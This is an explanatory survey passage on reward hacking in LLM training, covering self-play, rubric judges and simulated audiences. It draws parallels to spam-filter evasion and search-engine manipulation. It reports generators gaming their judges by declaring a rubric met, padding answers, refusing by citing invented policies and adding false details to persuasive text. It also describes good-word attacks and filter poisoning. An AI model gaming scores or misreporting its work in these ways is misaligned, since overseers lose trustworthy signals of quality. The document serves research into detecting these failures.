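The generator in the self-play experiment trained only on verdicts from its own model. If it had learned that model's peculiarities, judges from other model families should have caught the new mistakes. Zhou had several such judges mark the answers from one of the three runs. The last column of the table is the percentage of correct answers accepted minus the percentage of wrong answers accepted, so a judge that can't tell correct answers from wrong ones scores zero.

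| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | Correct minus wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the trained model's family and size) | 65% → 91% | 31 → 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% → 83% | 36 → 10 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% → 77% | 38 → 17 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% → 92% | 21 → 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% → 57% | 27 → 8 |

Llama seems to have resisted best, but it also became less likely to accept correct answers and ended up nearly as bad as the others at telling right answers from wrong ones. On 255 questions, all three families accepted a wrong answer after self-play, though they had not all done so before. On 117 of these, none of the three had accepted the earlier answer.

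Zhou's explanation is that a judge without a reference answer grades a solution on how plausible it looks, and that plausible working looks much the same to every model family. That would also explain why the same routine worked on both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. Requiring judges from three families to agree still let through 55% of the wrong answers, whereas a judge that had to commit to its own answer before grading accepted about 1% of them.

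Exploits can transfer between judges. This weakens a popular defence of judge-based training, that other judges also give the outputs higher scores. *How2Everything* (2026) trained three generators to write how-to instructions against its own judge, and their scores rose by 10 to 13 points. When GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the outputs, the gains were 64% to 105% as large, so they can't come mainly from quirks of the training judge. Much of the improvement is probably real, and nothing suggests that the generators had found anything like an invented policy. But GPT-4.1 also preferred the Llama generator's refusals, so agreement between judges doesn't prove that an improvement is real.

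### Marking against a rubric

One way to make a judge harder to fool is to have it score against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, instead of giving an overall impression. The judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the score is the weighted sum. The shop might give 3 points for stating a kettle's capacity, 2 for explaining how to descale it and 1 for mentioning the warranty. A description that covers only capacity and warranty then scores 4 out of 6, or 0.67.

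In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was gpt-oss-120b, which Liu and colleagues had used as their gold judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 served as the reference, applying the same rubrics to the same responses. On the original generator's medical answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of criteria and the strong one on 92.1%.

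As training goes on, a judge credits criteria that it did not credit before. Some of this new credit reflects better answers and some reflects errors. Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints 25 steps apart on 300 test questions and defined

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects / weight of all new credits.

Suppose the judge newly credits one description for its capacity (weight 3) and another for its descaling instructions (weight 2). If all three panel members say that the second description contains no descaling instructions, the exploitation rate is 2/5, or 40%.

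With the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The judge's scores climbed steeply throughout, while the panel's rose much less and levelled off. With the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. For larger generators, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate under the weak judge also started near 39% in medicine and rose by about 25 percentage points.

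The rate counts only new credit, so a rate of 65% doesn't mean that 65% of the output is exploitative. It can rise when there is less genuine improvement, even if the number of mistaken credits stays the same. The comparison between judges is also partly circular, since the researchers picked the strong judge for its agreement with the panel, and the rate counts disagreements with the panel. The trends are more informative than the levels because, as *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out, a judge that is always too generous by the same amount shifts its curve but can't make two curves drift apart.

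The contrast also appears on HealthBench, an outside set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The generator trained on the weak judge did best there at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained on the strong judge kept nearly all of its gain. Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the panel with medical and scientific experts on separate responses, and the panel agreed with the experts about as well as human raters agree with each other. However, each setup had only one training run.

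The errors were rather ordinary. In 36.0% of the 53,447 mistaken credits, the response met only part of a criterion, such as giving one of two required facts. In 34.6%, the judge read in something that the response didn't say, and in 29.4% it accepted a related point or the right general topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. The generator drifted by drawing more of the same kinds of error from the judge, whereas in the maths runs of Lyu and colleagues a single string could take over a generator's output.

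### Blind spots in the rubric itself

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward bad writing if the rubric leaves something out. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical generator trained on the strong judge with answers from the original model. Their panel of three models preferred the trained generator on 85.8% of questions when it marked by the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the rubric.

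The panel also rated separate aspects of the answers from 1 to 7. Training improved completeness by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Responses became 2.8 times as long.

The rubrics encouraged this, because 90.2% of their weight was on things a response should include and only 8.6% was on avoiding errors or unwanted content. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) quotes two criteria for what to include. One requires the response to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, and the other requires it to advise consulting a healthcare provider. During training, the share of criteria satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for things to include and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for things to avoid.

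The shop can list what a kettle description should mention, but not every false or irrelevant detail a generator might add. A description that gives the capacity, descaling instructions and warranty therefore gets full marks even if it also cites a ten-year test that never happened.

The evidence for this mechanism is correlational, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not test it by changing the weights. When judging without a rubric, the panel also had instructions to mark down long answers with several errors, which must have counted against the trained generator. A panel with other instructions might have favoured the original less often. Still, the pattern held in all four main runs. The trained generator did best in the science run with the strong judge, and even there it won only 37.6% of comparisons on overall quality.

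### Credit for claims and catchphrases

A judge sometimes credits a response with meeting a criterion because the response says it does. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained generators on science questions with Qwen3-32B as the rubric judge. One generator had first learned to copy answers that a larger model wrote while it could see the rubric. When asked to derive a Boltzmann distribution, this generator stated that the derivation was complete, that the answer ran to at least 7,000 words and that it met the rubric, and the judge gave it a perfect score.

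After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a search for typical phrases flagged 75.2% of this generator's responses. When the same judge marked the flagged responses again, with an instruction to give no credit for bare claims, the generator's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. A second generator was trained differently before reinforcement learning. It wrote its own drafts and learned from a larger model's word-by-word predictions on them. The search flagged only 1.7% of its responses, and its score fell only from 0.894 to 0.889. Both generators faced the same judge, so the difference probably came from their habits before reinforcement learning, as the idea of exposure would suggest.

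Real judges have many errors at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a generator is responding to. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted one error at a time. They trained Qwen3-4B on an ordinary judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever the response had one of four features: particular words, a fixed format, blessings or self-praise. They tested each feature separately, in one run on general instructions and one on medical questions.

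The generator exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. It generally started sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to accompany good answers in the first 60 steps, perhaps because training reinforced the feature along with those answers. The generator did not exploit the bonus in the other two runs. The researchers suspect the rewarded feature was too rare for it to find in time.

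The damage also varied. Training without a bonus raised the generator's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. The score rose only to 44.4 with a bonus for particular words and to 43.2 with a bonus for blessings, and it fell to 36.1 with a bonus for self-praise. So a generator can drift and still score slightly higher than it did before training, though lower than it would have with a sound judge.

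### Text tuned to simulated audiences

A company might also train its generator on whether customers like the text rather than on its quality. El and Zou (2025) tried this with simulated people in *Moloch's Bargain*. Two generators, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news events. For each product, candidate or event, 20 copies of GPT-4o-mini with different personas chose between two versions and explained their choice.

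El and Zou then fine-tuned the generators on the winning versions. In a variant called text feedback, the generators also learned to predict the audience's explanations. GPT-4o checked the resulting texts for problems, and human raters validated its checks. The table shows the percentage of texts with each problem before and after training with text feedback.

| Problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
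| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.9 → 1.3 | 2.3 → 2.6 |
| Elections: populism | 26.7 → 29.9 | 23.0 → 25.0 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7 → 7.2 | 5.1 → 6.4 |
| Social media: encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.6 → 1.9 | 1.0 → 1.4 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7 → 4.8 | 7.8 → 5.5 |

Nine of the ten figures rose, even though the generators were told to stay truthful. A pitch for a watch case added a "soft and flexible silicone material" that was not in the product data, and a post about a bombing changed the reported death toll from at least 78 to 80.

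Most of the absolute changes are small, although the relative increases reach 188.6% for Qwen's disinformation on social media. The changes also don't consistently match gains in success. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but won only about half a percentage point more often against the untrained version, while Llama's posts became more popular and contained less disinformation. Because the comparison is with the untrained generators, it can't separate the effect of choosing winners from the effect of fine-tuning on similar texts, whether or not they won.

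Whether this is drift depends on the standard the scorer is meant to apply. If the aim is to predict what people will buy, the simulated audience did reasonably well. Human participants whom El and Zou showed pairs of product descriptions chose the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). If the shop wants honest descriptions that sell, the simulated audience has a blind spot, because it saw only the pitches and could not check them against the product data. Replacing the simulated customers with real ones would not remove that blind spot.

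### Do stronger judges help?

Across the experiments, a generator could raise a judge's scores without improving its own work, and this depended on the generator's habits as well as the judge's errors. The generator also didn't need to be especially capable. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters fooled much larger judges, and in medicine the exploitation rate rose about equally for small and large generators.

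The results conflict on whether a stronger judge reduces exploitation. In the rubric experiments, a stronger judge kept exploitation low and roughly constant. Liu and colleagues also found that larger judges delayed the decline, and Wang cites a 2025 creative writing experiment in which the scorer's size mattered more than any other part of the setup. But Zhou's 14-billion-parameter judge accepted 77% of the wrong answers produced by self-play. Zhao and colleagues found that larger judges were often more vulnerable to empty phrases, and Lyu and colleagues found that generators exploited a fine-tuned judge in more runs than they exploited the less accurate model it was tuned from.

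Part of the conflict comes from the word "stronger", which can mean larger, more accurate or better at reasoning. Accuracy is the least reliable of these when it comes from fine-tuning, because a judge can learn to mark ordinary answers well without learning anything about the odd ones that a generator produces later. Wang finds that generators exploit better judges less deeply, but limits this finding to general-purpose models without such fine-tuning. A judge can also seem more accurate than it is. Wahi tuned a judge's prompt until it agreed with human labels on 80% of a 15-project sample, but it agreed on only 51.9% of the full set of 54 projects.

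The strength of optimization also matters. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes training on GSM8K with a judge of only 1.5 billion parameters that could see the correct answers. Without a penalty to constrain training, the judge's scores rose sharply while accuracy on test problems peaked early, and the generator filled its answers with brackets and HTML tags. Nobody had taught it to do this, so the absence of such behaviour in the unseeded runs of Lyu and colleagues doesn't generalize to every setup. A KL penalty prevented the worst of this behaviour. A penalty on large gradients, which favours generators whose reward changes little when their parameters do, worked better, and training with it and a weaker judge matched training with a stronger judge alone. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, got no benefit from a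 KL penalty.

The results for gpt-oss-120b are the hardest to reconcile. As a rubric judge it kept exploitation low, but as a gold judge it gave top marks to refusals based on an invented policy. The task may explain the difference, because a rubric lists particular facts and a refusal contains none of them. The length of training may also explain it. The medical runs lasted fewer than 500 steps, whereas the gold scores in Liu and colleagues' runs, which used larger batches, rose sharply only after 700 to 1,000 steps. Nobody has yet tested whether gpt-oss-120b would keep exploitation low as a rubric judge for that long.

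## Spam senders and spam filters

In nearly all the experiments so far, the scorer stayed the same while the generator changed. Email spam, by contrast, is a case of co-evolution. Spammers have been rewording their messages to get past filters for more than two decades, and the people who run the filters have kept changing them too. Archives have kept millions of these messages, so spam is one of the longest records of content adapting to an automated scorer.

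The generator here is a sender with some mailing software, and the scorer is the filter. All spam is bad by the filter's standard, so any spam that gets through is in a blind spot, and drift would show as a growing share getting through. (Spam researchers call a missed spam message a "false negative" and use "false positive" for legitimate mail that a filter blocks, the reverse of the usage for judges above.)

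### A filter made of word weights

The standard spam filter of the early 2000s was naive Bayes. It starts from mail that people have labelled as spam or legitimate, and gives each word a weight:

weight = log(share of spam containing the word / share of legitimate mail containing it).

Words more common in spam have positive weights, and words more common in legitimate mail have negative ones. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message, plus a constant for how common spam is overall, and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. The method is called "naive" because adding the weights treats the words as unrelated.

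Suppose half of all mail is spam, so the constant is zero. If the filter blocks a message when the odds that it is spam exceed 9 to 1, the threshold is log 9, or 2.20. The percentages below are invented.

| Word | In spam | In legitimate mail | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| pills | 8% | 0.4% | +3.00 |
| discount | 12% | 3% | +1.39 |
| click | 20% | 10% | +0.69 |
| meeting | 1% | 5% | −1.61 |
| attached | 1% | 4% | −1.39 |

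A message containing the first three words has a total score of 5.08, or odds of 160 to 1 that it is spam, and the filter blocks it. If the sender adds "meeting" and "attached", the total falls to 2.08, or odds of 8 to 1, and the filter lets the message through. The sales pitch is the same, so the entire drop in the score is error.

### The sender's move and the filter's reply

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modelled spam filtering as a game between the sender and the filter's operator. The sender earns 20 points for each spam message that gets through and loses points for every change made to it, at 1 point per added word in the simplest version. The operator earns 1 point for each message sorted correctly and loses 1 for each spam message let through. The operator loses 10, 100 or 1,000 points for blocking a legitimate message, because missing real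 mail is much worse than seeing an advertisement.

The sender moves first, knowing the filter's weights, and looks for the changes that bring the total below the threshold with the smallest penalty. If the sender can only add words, and each carries the same penalty, it adds the words with the most negative weights until the message passes. In the example above, the disguise carries a penalty of 2 points and gains 20. If a message is so blatant that the penalty for disguising it would exceed 20 points, the sender leaves it unchanged.

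The operator then responds with a filter that accounts for the disguise. For each incoming message, the filter identifies the original spam messages that the sender would have turned into this one and adds up their frequencies. An email about pills, discounts and an attached meeting agenda now counts as likely spam. The same reasoning can clear legitimate mail, because a message that looks like undisguised spam but would have been easy to disguise probably didn't come from a spammer.

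Dalvi and colleagues tested both moves on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The table shows how many spam messages each filter missed when it lost 10 points for blocking a legitimate message.

| Sender's tactic | Ordinary filter | Filter that expects the tactic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | not tested |
| Adding words, priced per word | 481 | 93 |
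| Adding words, priced by length | 477 | 94 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding words got every spam message past the ordinary filter, while the second filter did as well as if nobody had tampered with the mail. But the second filter had a large advantage, because it was built with exact knowledge of the sender's costs and strategy, and the sender assumed the filter had not changed.

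When both sides kept adapting in the word-adding game, the operator's results alternated between two levels instead of settling. The sender added innocent-looking words to spam, so the filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam. The sender then stopped using them, the filter began to treat them as innocent again, and the sender went back to them. The filter that accounted for the tactic still beat an ordinary one in every round.

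### Good-word attacks

Real senders don't know a filter's weights. In 2005, Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* measured how well a sender could get spam past a filter without knowing them. They trained two filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled, and tested them on 10,000 messages from the first eight days of May 2004. Both filters add up word weights, but maximum entropy sets the weights jointly to predict the labels as well as possible. Both blocked 10% of legitimate mail, a high figure that partly reflects mistakes in the labels.

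The table shows how many added words it took to get half of the blocked spam through, using the best result for each method of choosing words.

| How the sender chose the words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Common in ordinary English | 898 | 845 |
| Much more common in ordinary English than in spam | 112 | 149 |
| Quick search using test messages | 59 | 20 |
| Thorough search using test messages | 29 | 9 |

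Adding random dictionary words to messages made them look more like spam to the filters. So many senders had already done this that the filters had learned to treat such words as signs of spam.

The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes on ordinary mail, but a sender who could test words on it could fool it more easily. It gave a few words very large weights, and those words were the most useful for a sender to find. When Lowd and Meek trained a version with smaller weights, the attacks needed 60% to 100% more words, but that version was still more vulnerable than naive Bayes.

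Retraining was the only defence they found effective. They took 5,000 test messages, disguised the spam among them with words found by searching, and retrained each filter on the original data plus these messages, which they weighted more heavily. They then repeated the attack on another 5,000 messages. Before retraining, naive Bayes had blocked 63% to 87% less spam when attacked, and maximum entropy more than 99% less. Afterwards, both filters blocked about as much spam under attack as they originally had without one.

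In the example above, if spammers used "meeting" so heavily that it appeared in 10% of spam and still in 5% of legitimate mail, its weight would rise from −1.61 to +0.69, and adding it would make a message more likely to be blocked. But Lowd and Meek tested only one round of retraining, and they say they assumed, and hoped, that operators could retrain faster than senders could find new words.

Retraining can also make a filter block more legitimate mail. If a filter learns to treat "meeting" as a sign of spam, it will also give messages about real meetings a higher spam score. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) re-examined data from one early experiment and found that the altered filter classified too many messages as spam, so it blocked more legitimate mail. Senders can also cause this on purpose. In 2008, Nelson and colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled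 1% of the training messages could make a statistical filter unusable. One of the two defences they tried greatly reduced the damage.

### Old spam and new filters

The main evidence of what spammers actually did comes from running archived spam through SpamAssassin, a free filter with hundreds of hand-written rules that each detect a particular technique. One rule matches misspellings of "Viagra", for example, and another matches subject lines in capitals.

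In *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques* (2006), Pu and Webb tracked 495 of these rules over three years of spam, at an average of 38,889 messages a month, or about 1.4 million in all. Irwin and Friedman's *Spam Construction Trends* reports that 48% of the techniques in that study declined to nearly nothing, 13% persisted, and 39% fluctuated or followed mixed patterns. Irwin and Friedman repeated the analysis with 169,274 messages collected between July 2003 and August 2007, and classed 51% of the techniques as extinct, 31% as persistent and 18% as mixed.

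The two sets of figures aren't closely comparable. Pu and Webb had not published their method for sorting the techniques, so Irwin and Friedman wrote their own, and they used a different version of SpamAssassin. Their "extinct" group also includes techniques that were hardly ever present, so it overstates how many tactics senders gave up.

Neither study compared filters from different years, but Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010) did in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*. They ran 2,223,353 spam messages, collected between March 1998 and February 2010, through each of six versions of SpamAssassin released from 2002 to 2009. They used only the rules about a message's content and headers, because they couldn't reconstruct old blacklists of known senders.

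For each version, they counted how often its newly added rules matched each year's spam. The matches peaked around the year of release and then declined, except for the 2009 version, which was too recent to judge. The sharpest change was in the January 2007 version, which was the best match of the six for more than 65% of the spam from 2006 but for less than 30% of the spam from 2007.

Senders seem to have reacted to each release, but some of this pattern would appear even if they hadn't. Developers write rules for the spam they have recently seen, so a new version fits recent spam best. Spam from before a release also matched its new rules less often, and those senders can't have been avoiding rules that didn't exist yet. Any steady turnover in products, fashions and mailing software would produce a similar peak. The archive has no comparison group of senders who faced no filter, so it can't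 show how much of the decline was adaptation.

The histories of individual techniques are just as mixed. Subject lines in capitals fell from 13% of spam before SpamAssassin had a rule against them to 1% afterwards, and invalid message identifiers imitating Microsoft Outlook fell from 23% to 1%. But illegal characters in subject lines rose from 1% to 5% after SpamAssassin added a rule against them. Tricks that used HTML to hide words declined, as Pu and Webb had noted, but the decline began at the end of 2003, before the first rules against them appeared in the June 2004 version. Perhaps other filters had caught them earlier.

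Calais Guerra and colleagues also grouped the messages by which versions flagged them as spam.

| Share of all messages | Flagged by versions from 2002–2005 | By the 2007 version | By the 2009 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41% | 57–88% | 98% | 97% |
| 36% | 2–22% | 100% | 99% |
| 12% | 1–20% | 0% | 100% |
| 11% | 2–17% | 33% | 0% |

The extreme percentages result partly from how the spam was grouped. But even the old versions caught most of the largest group, and it still made up about a fifth of the spam at the end of the period. The second group fell in a large blind spot of the early versions. It remained close to half of all spam in 2010, although the 2007 and 2009 versions caught nearly all of it.

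Spam in the last group was most common before 2002. Calais Guerra and colleagues suspect that even older versions had caught it and that developers later dropped the rules because it had become rare. The 2009 version added 92 rules and removed 253. Removing rules keeps a filter manageable, but it can reopen old blind spots, so the researchers suggest combining old and new filters.

They also cite an earlier analysis of 2,500 spam messages by Sullivan, which found that most of the variation in technique was unrelated to time. One dimension that stayed constant over the years captured 70% of the information, and one that changed captured 16%. Sullivan concluded that spam evolves slowly and that its volatility is a myth. The sample was small, but the long survival of easily detected spam also suggests slow change.

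### When retraining settles down

The word-adding game in which neither side settled is an example of a wider problem, where a model changes the data on which its operators will next train it. *Performative Prediction* (2020) gives a general account of this. Let θ stand for a filter's settings and D(θ) for the mail that arrives while that filter is in use. Retraining chooses the settings that would have worked best on the mail that arrived under the current ones:

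θ_next = the settings with the lowest average loss on D(θ_now).

A filter is at a stable point if it is already the best filter for the mail that senders write in response to it, so retraining leaves it unchanged.

Suppose an operator penalizes one sales word, and each month sets the penalty to the number of times the word appeared per 100 spam messages the month before. With no penalty, senders use the word 10 times per 100 messages, and each point of penalty lowers that number by 0.5. Starting from zero, the penalty goes to 10, 5, 7.5 and 6.25, and settles at about 6.67. But if each point lowers the number by 1, the penalty alternates between 0 and 10 forever. *Performative Prediction* has an example that alternates in the same way.

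There is a condition that rules this out. As *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) states it, repeated retraining converges to a unique stable point if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the sensitivity, which measures how far the data can shift per unit change in the settings. The loss must curve upwards by at least γ as the settings move away from their best values, and β limits how fast its slope can change when the settings or the data change. If the operator in the example minimizes half the squared difference between the penalty and the word count, γ and β are both 1. The sensitivity is 0.5 in the first case, which meets the condition, and 1 in the second, which doesn't.

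If the condition fails, retraining may still settle, but it isn't guaranteed to. Real spam could easily fail the condition, because a sender who discovers that a message is just over the threshold may rewrite all of it, so a small change to the filter can cause a large change in the mail. Retraining can also settle without solving the problem. In the first case, senders still use the word almost 7 times per 100 messages.

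Training on older data as well can help. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, proved that retraining on data from several earlier rounds reaches a stable point in a wider class of problems, and found that it also got there faster on several benchmarks. Suppose the operator in the case that never settled averages the word counts of the last two months. The penalty then goes 0, 10, 5, 2.5, 6.25, 5.63, 4.06 and eventually settles at 5. With the older data, the filter still penalizes a tactic for a time after senders drop it, which is also the reason for keeping old SpamAssassin rules.

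### AI-written spam

Language models let senders reword messages at almost no cost, which could make evasion much easier. The best measurements of how often senders do this come from *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025), a study by university researchers and the email security company Barracuda. It covers hundreds of thousands of malicious or unsolicited emails from February 2022 to April 2025. The researchers measured how often their detectors mistook human writing for AI writing by running them on emails from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which were almost certainly written by people.

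The AI-written share rose steadily after that release. By April 2025, it had reached at least 51% of spam and 14% of business email compromise, in which a criminal typically asks a senior employee for a wire transfer. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that the AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors than those written by people, but were no more urgent. Some were reworded versions of the same message.

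Members of the team differ on why attackers use AI. Barracuda's summary concludes that attackers mainly use it to refine their emails and possibly their English. It adds that they "appear" to be testing different wordings to see which get past defences and attract more clicks. Hao, quoted in TechRepublic's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*, names evading filters first, then better grammar and spelling.

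The data can't show whether AI-written spam is better at evading the filter, because they include only emails that Barracuda detected. If AI-written spam were very good at evasion, much of it would be missing from the sample, and its true share of all spam would be higher than the detected share. If it were no better at evasion than other spam, the detected share could still have risen because the tools are cheap and convenient. The reworded copies don't settle the question either, since a sender could produce them to avoid filters that look for duplicates or to find out which version sells best. To measure evasion, researchers would need to know what fraction of all AI-written spam and of all human-written spam the filter catches, and how those fractions change over time.

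*Next-Generation Phishing* (2024) used GPT-4 and Llama 3 to rephrase phishing emails from an existing collection and tested both versions on Gmail's filter, SpamAssassin and Proofpoint, a commercial product. It reports that current detectors had difficulty with the rephrased emails, but that training models on such emails improved detection. Researchers did the rephrasing for a laboratory test, so the result is evidence of a blind spot that spam senders could use. It is not yet known whether their spam is drifting into it. So far, the field evidence shows better-written spam and more variants, but no measured rise in the share that gets through.

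### Differences from model training

Spammers intend to deceive the filter, while a generator in training can exploit a judge's blind spots without any such intent. Intent makes spammers more inventive, but it also limits how far their messages can drift because, as Dalvi and colleagues point out, a sender won't change a message so much that it no longer sells the product. A lone bracket might pass a spam filter, but it wouldn't sell anything. A generator trained only on a judge's score doesn't have this limit.

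Senders also learn much less from each attempt than a generator trained against a reward model, which gets a precise score for every output. Senders may find out whether a test message arrived, but they don't normally learn how close it came to the filter's threshold.

Each attempt also uses some of the sender's resources. The thorough word search took more than 60,000 test messages on average. Lowd and Meek think that even 100,000 would be reasonable for getting 10 million emails past a filter, but that 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. Model training routinely involves this many queries, and nobody tries to block them.

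An exploit against a fixed scorer keeps working, but a spam filter can be retrained to treat a word that seemed innocent last month as a sign of spam. Retraining limits how long any one blind spot lasts, though it also gives senders a reason to keep looking for others.

Finally, spam comes from many senders who adapt at different speeds or not at all, whereas all of a generator's output after a training update comes from the new version. In 2010, SpamAssassin's newest rules best matched about 60% of spam, and older rules best matched the rest. Calais Guerra and colleagues suggest that some senders relied on outdated mailing software or still believed that the old tricks worked.

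## Web publishers and search rankings

Search engine optimization (SEO) is the practice of changing web pages so that they rank higher in search results. Fortune (2024) reports that it was a $76 billion business in 2023. SEO ranges from writing clearer headings to creating thousands of fake links, so a page that climbs the rankings may deserve its new position, unlike spam that gets past a filter. A page's rise is therefore evidence of drift only if a reference measure shows that the page is bad.

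### Links as votes

Early search engines ranked pages largely by the words on them, which any publisher could change. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who founded Google, added a signal that seemed harder to fake, which was links from other people's pages. Their formula, PageRank, is

PR(page) = (1 − d)/N + d × sum of [PR(linking page) / number of links on that page].

N is the number of pages on the web, and d is usually 0.85. The formula describes someone who follows a random link 85% of the time and otherwise jumps to a random page. A page's PageRank is the share of time this person spends there. A link therefore counts for more when it comes from a page with a high PageRank and few other links.

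This worked well while people linked to pages because they found them useful. But even a page that nobody links to has a PageRank of 0.15/N. If the shop creates 1,000 such pages, each with a single link to its kettle page, the kettle page has 1 + 0.85 × 1,000 = 851 times the PageRank of a page without incoming links. If it links back to those 1,000 pages and to nothing else, the figure rises to about 3,067. This arrangement is called a link farm. The kettle page is no better than before, so the whole increase is error.

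### Google's countermeasures

In February 2011, Google introduced a change, later known as Panda, that lowered the ranking of sites with copied or unhelpful content. Google said the change noticeably affected 11.8% of searches in the United States. Google also had something close to a reference measure in the data from a Chrome extension that let users block sites they disliked. It had not used this data to design Panda, but the change dealt with 84% of the few dozen sites that users blocked most often.

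Google's Penguin update followed in April 2012. It targeted sites that broke Google's rules, for example through link schemes or keyword stuffing (repeating search terms unnaturally often). Google estimated that it noticeably affected about 3.1% of searches in English. Since 2016, Penguin has discounted the spam itself instead of lowering the ranking of a whole site, so link farms gain their owners nothing and site owners have less reason to point bad links at rivals.

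In March 2024, Google replaced its rule against automatically generated spam with a broader one against "scaled content abuse". The new rule covers producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings, whether people, software or both write them. Google explained that it had become harder to tell whether a page was purely automated. In April 2024 it reported that its changes had reduced low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 45%, more than the 40% it had expected. Google measured this itself and didn't publish the underlying data. The rule also depends on a publisher's purpose, which software can only infer from features of the pages. Enforcing it automatically therefore requires another scorer, which may have its own blind spots.

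### A year of product reviews

*Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) examined product reviews at a time when complaints about worsening search results were mostly anecdotal. Many reviews contain affiliate links, which earn the publisher a commission when readers click or buy, so a publisher can profit from a high ranking without testing the products.

The researchers wrote 7,392 queries such as "best headphones" and collected the top 20 results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which passes on Google's results. They did this once in August 2022 and then roughly every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023, collecting 6.6 million results in total. For comparison, they ran the same queries on ChatNoir, a simple research engine that searches a fixed collection of popular pages.

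Affiliate links appeared on 29% of the pages from Google, 42% of those from Bing and 18% of those from ChatNoir, but on only 2.35% of pages in the whole collection that ChatNoir searches. On Google and Bing, higher-ranked pages had more affiliate links on average, and their text was simpler and more repetitive. The correlation of −0.99 between rank and affiliate links was calculated from 20 averages, one for each position. Bevendorff and colleagues couldn't predict the rank of an individual page from these features.

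Google's updates helped for a while. After two updates in August and September 2022, several spam sites vanished from the results. The number of affiliate links on the most heavily monetized pages fell after those updates and again after updates in February and April 2023, but such pages slowly recovered in between. Google's results still contained somewhat less affiliate spam at the end of the year than at the start. Bing's results improved more, but they had been worse to begin with. The vocabulary of the pages became less varied on every engine, which the researchers took as a sign that text quality had not improved.

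The data don't support the headline of 404 Media's article about the study, *Google Search Really Has Gotten Worse, Researchers Find*. Search Engine Roundtable, a trade publication, pointed out that the study itself describes some improvement. Google replied that the study looked narrowly at product reviews and did not reflect the overall quality of search. It added that the study had found Google improving and ahead of its competitors.

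Google's points are fair, but a more basic limit is that nobody rated whether the individual pages were useful. The study used affiliate links and repetitive wording as signs of low quality, but an honest comparison of 20 kettles would also repeat itself and might earn commissions. The researchers did classify the most common sites by hand, and for Google they counted 9% as spam and another 16% as "review farms" that mass-produce low-effort lists. The study also has no results from before August 2022, so it can't show whether Google had become worse over the longer term.

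### Copying the winner

Pages on the real web change for many reasons, so researchers have organized competitions in which people edit pages only to rank higher. Raifer, Raiber and colleagues (2017), in *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory*, had 52 students write pages of up to 150 words for 31 queries, such as "used car parts". For almost every query, five students competed over eight rounds. They saw the previous round's pages and ranking but knew little about the ranking algorithm, and they earned extra credit in their exam for ranking high.

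Publishers who lost copied earlier winners. Pages that lost at least four rounds before winning had gradually become more like those winners, for example in how many of the query's words they contained and how varied their vocabulary was.

This is sensible if, for example, the algorithm scores pages highest at one particular length and lower the further they are from it. If a 50-word page loses to a 100-word page, its author can infer that anything under 50 words would do worse, so the safe move is towards 100. Raifer and colleagues proved a general version of this for rankings with a single peak. Their own algorithm had a more complicated shape, but the students didn't know that.

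The share of relevant pages fell during the competition, which the researchers saw as a harmful effect of SEO. But some of the decline came from a rule the organizers had added. From the second round, the algorithm also rewarded pages for differing from the relevant example everyone had started with, and students responded by adding noise and irrelevant information. Keyword stuffing mostly declined until the fifth round, when the organizers raised the rewards for ranking high. It then increased.

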